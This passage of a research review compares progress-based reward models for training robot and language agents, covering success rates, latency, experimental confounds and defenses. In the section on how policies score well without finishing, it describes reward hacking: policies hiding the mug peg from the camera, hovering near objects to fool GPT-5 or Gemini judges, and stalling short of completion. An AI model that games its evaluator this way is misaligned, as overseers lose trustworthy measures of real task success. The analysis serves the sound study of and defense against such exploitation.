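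A judgment based on history also depends on earlier judgments. If an estimator recognizes each scoop 95% of the time, with independent errors, it catches all three in about 86% of attempts. Missing a scoop leads the robot to add a fourth, while counting one twice makes it stop too early. Schroeder and colleagues found that overlooked contacts and other brief changes were the main problem in 34% of the SOLE-R1 failures they reviewed.

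The amount of computation depends on how the history is stored. Suppose an estimator scores a one-minute attempt every four seconds, using one frame per second. If it processes the full video so far each time, it handles 480 frames in total. With four-frame snippets and a written record, it handles 60, although it also has to write and reread the record. The time per query stays constant instead of growing with the video, but the estimator may detect a finished task late, because it waits up to four seconds for the next query and then for the model to answer.

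Feeding back the previous estimate adds a different delay, because the model can't score a frame until it has scored the one before. SOLE-R1 took about 1 second per frame on average, compared with 9.2 seconds for GPT-5 and 8.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 would therefore need about three minutes to score a 20-frame attempt. That may be acceptable for labeling recordings afterward, but it is too slow for deciding when to stop a moving robot.

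ProgressCompass took 114.7 seconds per episode. Processing up to five episodes at once reduced the average to 39.5 seconds, but that doesn't help a single robot waiting for a verdict, since the system must confirm each step before it starts the next. One way it finds the end of a step is by looking for a peak in Robometer's score followed by a lasting drop, so in live use it would have to wait for that drop before proposing that the step was finished.

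## Do agents trained on these rewards finish more tasks?

In all five studies below, agents finished more tasks after training with judged progress. This doesn't prove that the progress judgments caused the improvement, because most of the agents also had a success signal, demonstrations or human help. The table shows the share of test attempts in which the agent finished the task, not predicted progress. Dopamine-RL is the training method built around Robo-Dopamine. A sparse reward is one the agent gets only for success.

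| System | Tasks | Success signal in training | Comparison | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAC | 4 real | its own done signal | about 30% before training | about 90% |
| Dopamine-RL | 8 real | its own progress estimate reaching 0.95 | 68.0% with a sparse reward | 95.2% |
| Dopamine-RL | 10 simulated | its own progress estimate reaching 0.95 | 79.9% with a sparse reward | 81.0% |
| Robometer, one stage | 1 real | its own success output | 20% before training | 85% |
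| Robometer, two stages | 1 real | its own success output | 20% before training | 70% |
| World Potential Model | 2 text worlds | the environment | 55.3% with outcomes only | 60.4% |
| SOLE-R1 | 40, including 6 real | none | 7 tasks solved with GPT-5 as the judge | 24 tasks solved |

In the last row, a task counts as solved if the policy succeeded in at least half of its test attempts.

### VLAC with and without human help

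Zhai and colleagues had a robot arm sweep up trash, move a bowl, unfold a mat and transfer rice. The policy had already learned from nearly 100 demonstrations and succeeded about 30% of the time. During reinforcement learning, VLAC supplied both the progress reward and the done signal, and success rose to about 90% within 200 attempts.

They also tried three kinds of human help. In the first, an operator reset the robot and the objects to positions where the policy often failed. In the second, the operator also demonstrated what to do in difficult situations. In the third, training replayed demonstrations that operators had recorded beforehand. The table shows how many of ten test attempts succeeded on each task.

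| Task | No help | Chosen starting positions | Guided exploration | Replayed demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep up trash | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Move a bowl | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Unfold a mat | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Transfer rice | 10 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Total out of 40 | 35 | 36 | 39 | 37 |

The best version had only four more successes than the version without help, so chance could explain the differences in final success. Help may have mattered more for speed, since Zhai and colleagues estimate that it made learning about 50% more efficient.

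All four versions used the same progress reward and done signal, so the experiment measures the effect of human help, not of progress rewards. A policy that already succeeds 30% of the time might have improved with the done signal alone. Dong and colleagues' robots started at about that rate and learned from a success detector without any progress score.

The policy was a small version of VLAC, so its own training on progress may also have helped. In a separate imitation test on five tasks, an 8-billion-parameter VLAC succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 16% for a version without progress pretraining. The weaker version often started the next step before finishing the current one, for example by trying to place an object it had failed to grasp.

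The number of attempts needed also depends on the setup. To reach 80% success at moving the bowl, eight robots learning together needed 64 attempts each, four needed 147 and two needed 325, for totals of 512, 588 and 650. Extra robots therefore saved time mainly by sharing the work. A single robot learning alone needed only about as many attempts as each robot in the group of four. Zhai and colleagues attribute this partly to the single robot's unchanging background, so a low attempt count may reflect an easier scene as well as a good reward.

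### Dopamine-RL and its baselines

Tan and colleagues used eight real tasks, including fitting a block onto pegs, capping a pen and zipping a bag. Policies trained only to imitate 50 demonstrations succeeded 9.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a sparse reward reached 68.0%, and Dopamine-RL reached 95.2%.

Learning speed was measured as the number of attempts each version needed to reach 80% of its own final success rate. The sparse version needed 183 and Dopamine-RL needed 150. But these counts understate the difference in speed, because 80% of the final rate is about 54% success for the sparse version and 76% for Dopamine-RL.

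In simulation, the two targets are almost equal, at 64% and 65%, so the attempt counts are easier to compare. Dopamine-RL needed 395 attempts, about 29% fewer than the 560 the sparse version needed. The progress reward made little difference to final success, which was 81.0% for Dopamine-RL and 79.9% for the sparse version.

The reward may not have been the only difference. In the main text, Tan and colleagues pair Dopamine-RL with the learning algorithm Cal-QL on real robots and name ConRFT as the sparse-reward baseline. In the appendix, however, they describe ConRFT as the algorithm for their real-world experiments. ConRFT extends Cal-QL with a different type of policy and an extra incentive to imitate demonstrations. Since the appendix lists settings for that incentive, Dopamine-RL and the baseline probably both used ConRFT. If Dopamine-RL used plain Cal-QL, part of the 27-point gap could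 come from the algorithm.

The simulated comparison has a similar problem. Tan and colleagues ran Dopamine-RL with two combinations of algorithm and starting policy, but their sparse-reward baseline used only PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The appendix gives 81% for the combination that used ReinFlow instead of PPO. If this is the 81.0% in the main comparison, the two methods differed in algorithm as well as reward, and possibly in starting policy.

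ConRFT also begins with 20 to 30 demonstrations and has a person correct unsafe actions during training. Dopamine-RL uses one demonstration per task to adapt its reward model, so the results don't show that a robot can reach 95% success without human help. Tan and colleagues also don't explain where the sparse baseline's success signal came from. If it came from a person or a separate detector, the methods being compared differed in their success signal as well as in whether they rewarded progress.

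### Robometer against RoboReward

The online experiments in *Robometer* began with π₀, a pretrained robot policy that succeeded 20% of the time. The learning method, DSRL, leaves this policy unchanged and alters its movements by learning which random noise to feed into it. After 10,000 steps, or at most 45 minutes, the policy trained with Robometer took the bowl out of the dish rack in 85% of test attempts, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On the two-stage task with the corn and the lid, the rates were 70% with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward.

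Each rate comes from 20 test attempts. The first task had 17 successes against 11, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference on the second task, 14 against 4, is much clearer. The paper gives Robometer's average advantage as 2.5 times, which is the average of the two tasks' success ratios. Averaging the success rates first gives 77.5% against 37.5%, or about 2 times.

Each reward model both supplied the step-by-step reward and decided when an attempt had succeeded, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better progress scores from that of better success detection. Success detection probably accounts for much of the gap, because RoboReward accepted many failures as successes during training on the bowl task. Combining RoboReward's progress scores with Robometer's success output in another run would help to settle this.

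A person can also supply the outcome of each attempt. π*₀.₆, a robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence, learns from attempts that people have labeled as successes or failures. These labels help train what *Robometer* describes as a value function for distance to the goal. RARM's real-robot training also relied on an operator to judge the outcome. Gains from such training are evidence that progress estimates can be useful when the outcome labels are correct, but they don't show that training would work as well if a model judged the outcomes.

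### Adding progress to a success reward

The most direct evidence for progress rewards comes from comparisons with sparse rewards, which are given only for success. *Robometer* tested two simulated tasks that policies eventually solved almost every time with a sparse reward. Policies learned two to four times as efficiently with a version of the Robometer reward model trained only on other simulated tasks from the same benchmark family. Versions trained without failed attempts, or without preferences between attempts, helped less. As in the Dopamine-RL simulations, progress rewards mainly reduced the number of attempts needed on tasks that policies could already learn with the sparse reward.

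Progress rewards can make a larger difference to final success when data are limited. In another experiment, policies learned two tasks from a fixed set of good and poor recordings, without practicing during training. With Robometer's rewards, they succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as with the better alternative on each task. Policies trained on RoboReward's five grades did about as well as those trained on the sparse reward. The researchers tried three discount factors for each reward and reported the best result, so all the success rates may be somewhat inflated. The policies also couldn't find new states that fooled the reward model, so the results may not carry over to a robot that learns through practice.

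Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison with language agents. Their World Potential Model scored progress against a list of milestones, while the environment reported whether each attempt had succeeded. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Agent | ALFWorld, outcomes only | ALFWorld, with progress | ScienceWorld, outcomes only | ScienceWorld, with progress |
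|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 53.9 | 60.5 | 51.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 68.7 | 72.1 | 66.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 48.4 | 53.6 | 43.0 | 46.1 |

The gain is modest but appears in all six comparisons, and both versions got their success labels from the same source. However, the two versions also assigned credit differently during training. The outcomes-only version used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task and gives every action in an attempt the same credit. If an agent picks up the right cup and then wanders around until time runs out, GRPO discourages both equally. The progress version gives each action its own credit. A version with separate credit for each action but no progress scores would show how much of the gain came from the scores. The progress version also used milestones from one successful expert attempt per task, which the outcomes-only version didn't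 use.

The progress version also discounts future rewards more steeply, multiplying them by 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94 per step. A success 50 steps away counts for 0.05 of its full value, compared with 0.61 at an ordinary discount of 0.99. The training signal for early actions in a long task therefore comes mostly from judged progress, so mistakes in those judgments matter more.

An agent may learn nothing from a sparse reward on a very hard task, because it often has no successes to reinforce. Schroeder and colleagues used progress rewards from SOLE-R1 to steer a pretrained policy toward a particular goal in a cluttered scene. Success rose from 2% to a median of 12%, so the robot still failed most of the time, but steering with a sparse reward failed entirely.

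### Progress as the only reward

Schroeder and colleagues also removed the success signal and the pretrained policy. In their main experiment, policies began with random actions and learned 40 tasks without demonstrations. The reward at each step was SOLE-R1's current progress score, scaled and limited to a fixed range, rather than the change in the score. Simulators and outside measurements determined true success, but neither the policy nor the reward model had access to the results. On the real robot, training lasted two hours, enough for about 150 attempts of 20 steps each.

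Policies trained on rewards from SOLE-R1 solved 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. The specialized reward models, including Robometer, had almost no success outside Meta-World's relatively simple tasks. Robometer did reach 85% on the bowl task, but the starting policy there already succeeded 20% of the time. A policy that starts with random actions needs useful rewards for clumsy movements that rarely appear in demonstrations.

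These results show that progress scores alone can teach a robot to reach a goal, but not that they can teach it when to stop. Each test attempt ran for a fixed number of steps and counted as a success if the robot reached the goal at any moment, even if it then undid the result. For example, a robot that lifted a can and immediately dropped it had succeeded. The number of tasks that the policies could finish without undoing them may therefore be lower than 24.

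### How policies score well without finishing

Rewarding the current level of progress can make it worthwhile for a robot to stop just short of completion, even if every score is correct. Suppose the robot is holding the mug on the peg, at a progress of 0.9. If it lets go, the mug either hangs, which gives a reward of 1 per step from then on, or falls and can't be recovered, which gives 0. Holding on gives 0.9 per step, so letting go gives more reward on average only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. Tan and colleagues reported this kind of stalling when they removed policy-invariant shaping.

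Other policies exploit errors in what the judge perceives. Schroeder and colleagues looked for them by comparing the highest progress the judge predicted during an attempt with the highest true reward the policy earned. They call a failure reward hacking if predicted progress is high but true reward is low, and signal-limited if both are low. In signal-limited failures, the judge's rewards are too weak or noisy for the policy to learn from.

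When GPT-5 or Gemini was the judge, many failures were reward hacking. The models sometimes mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for a grasp, and policies learned to create such views. In the mug task, a policy might use the gripper to block the camera's view of the peg so that the judge can't see that the mug isn't hanging.

The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause:

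| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reported success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Judge missed a contact or brief change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Object's state was unclear from the camera views | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Judge relied on cues such as closeness or alignment | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

These are shares of each model's failures, so they don't show how often each model failed. When SOLE-R1 relied on misleading cues, it usually gave moderate scores rather than reporting 100%. Moderate scores are less harmful than a false success, but they can still steer the robot toward states that don't lead to completing the task.

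Success detectors can also reward failures. RoboReward gave top grades for picking up the wrong object, which reinforced that mistake. With Robometer, the policy learned to avoid collisions and moving the wrong object, both common errors of the starting policy.

Policies also reach states that the reward model hasn't learned to score. Before adapting Robo-Dopamine to a new task, Tan and colleagues found that it sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalized good ones. If one of these errors gives a robot's random movements a high score, training makes those movements more common.

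### Which defenses helped?

Adapting the reward model to the task with one demonstration raised Dopamine-RL's success rate on three real tasks from 63.2% to 85.0%. Shaping and averaging the progress estimates also helped in the experiments described earlier.

Training the judge on failed attempts also made it harder to exploit. For the simulated part of SOLE-R1's training data, Schroeder and colleagues inserted random actions into successful demonstrations, so that the robot dropped or missed objects. They trained another version on reversed video segments instead of these failed attempts. Policies exploited that version more often by hovering near objects, lining up with them or hiding failures from view.

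Removing general training in spatial reasoning and in comparing several images also led to more reward hacking. Removing written reasoning instead made the scores flatter and noisier, and they often failed to rise when the gripper closed around an object. Policies then failed mainly because they had too little to learn from.

A cautious judge can be hard to fool but still give rewards that are hard to learn from. Most of SOLE-R1's failed tasks were signal-limited, and on many of these its scores also had a low correlation with the true reward. When the robot hovered near an object or repeatedly tapped a handle, SOLE-R1 correctly gave low scores, but it didn't reward the small improvements that might have led to success. Tests of a defense therefore need to measure whether policies finish more tasks, as well as whether they fool the judge less often.

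None of these defenses rules out exploitation. Schroeder and colleagues warn that policies can still exploit SOLE-R1's errors in unfamiliar states, and they recommend external safety limits and monitoring for real robots.

### Combinations still to compare

The five studies provide some evidence on adding progress to a success reward, replacing one reward model with another, and adding human help to VLAC. None of them trains policies on the same progress scores with and without a separate success detector, or compares a detector's verdicts with a person's while keeping the progress reward the same. Zhai and colleagues didn't test VLAC's done signal without its progress reward, and SOLE-R1's main experiment has no version that adds a success signal.

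A direct test would compare four versions of the same training setup, with either a detector or a person judging success, each with and without a progress reward. All four would need the same starting policy, learning algorithm, demonstrations and number of attempts. A person or simulator would score the final state of each test attempt. The comparison would also need more test attempts than most robot studies use. With 20 per version and success rates near 50%, even a difference of 30 percentage points could be due to chance.
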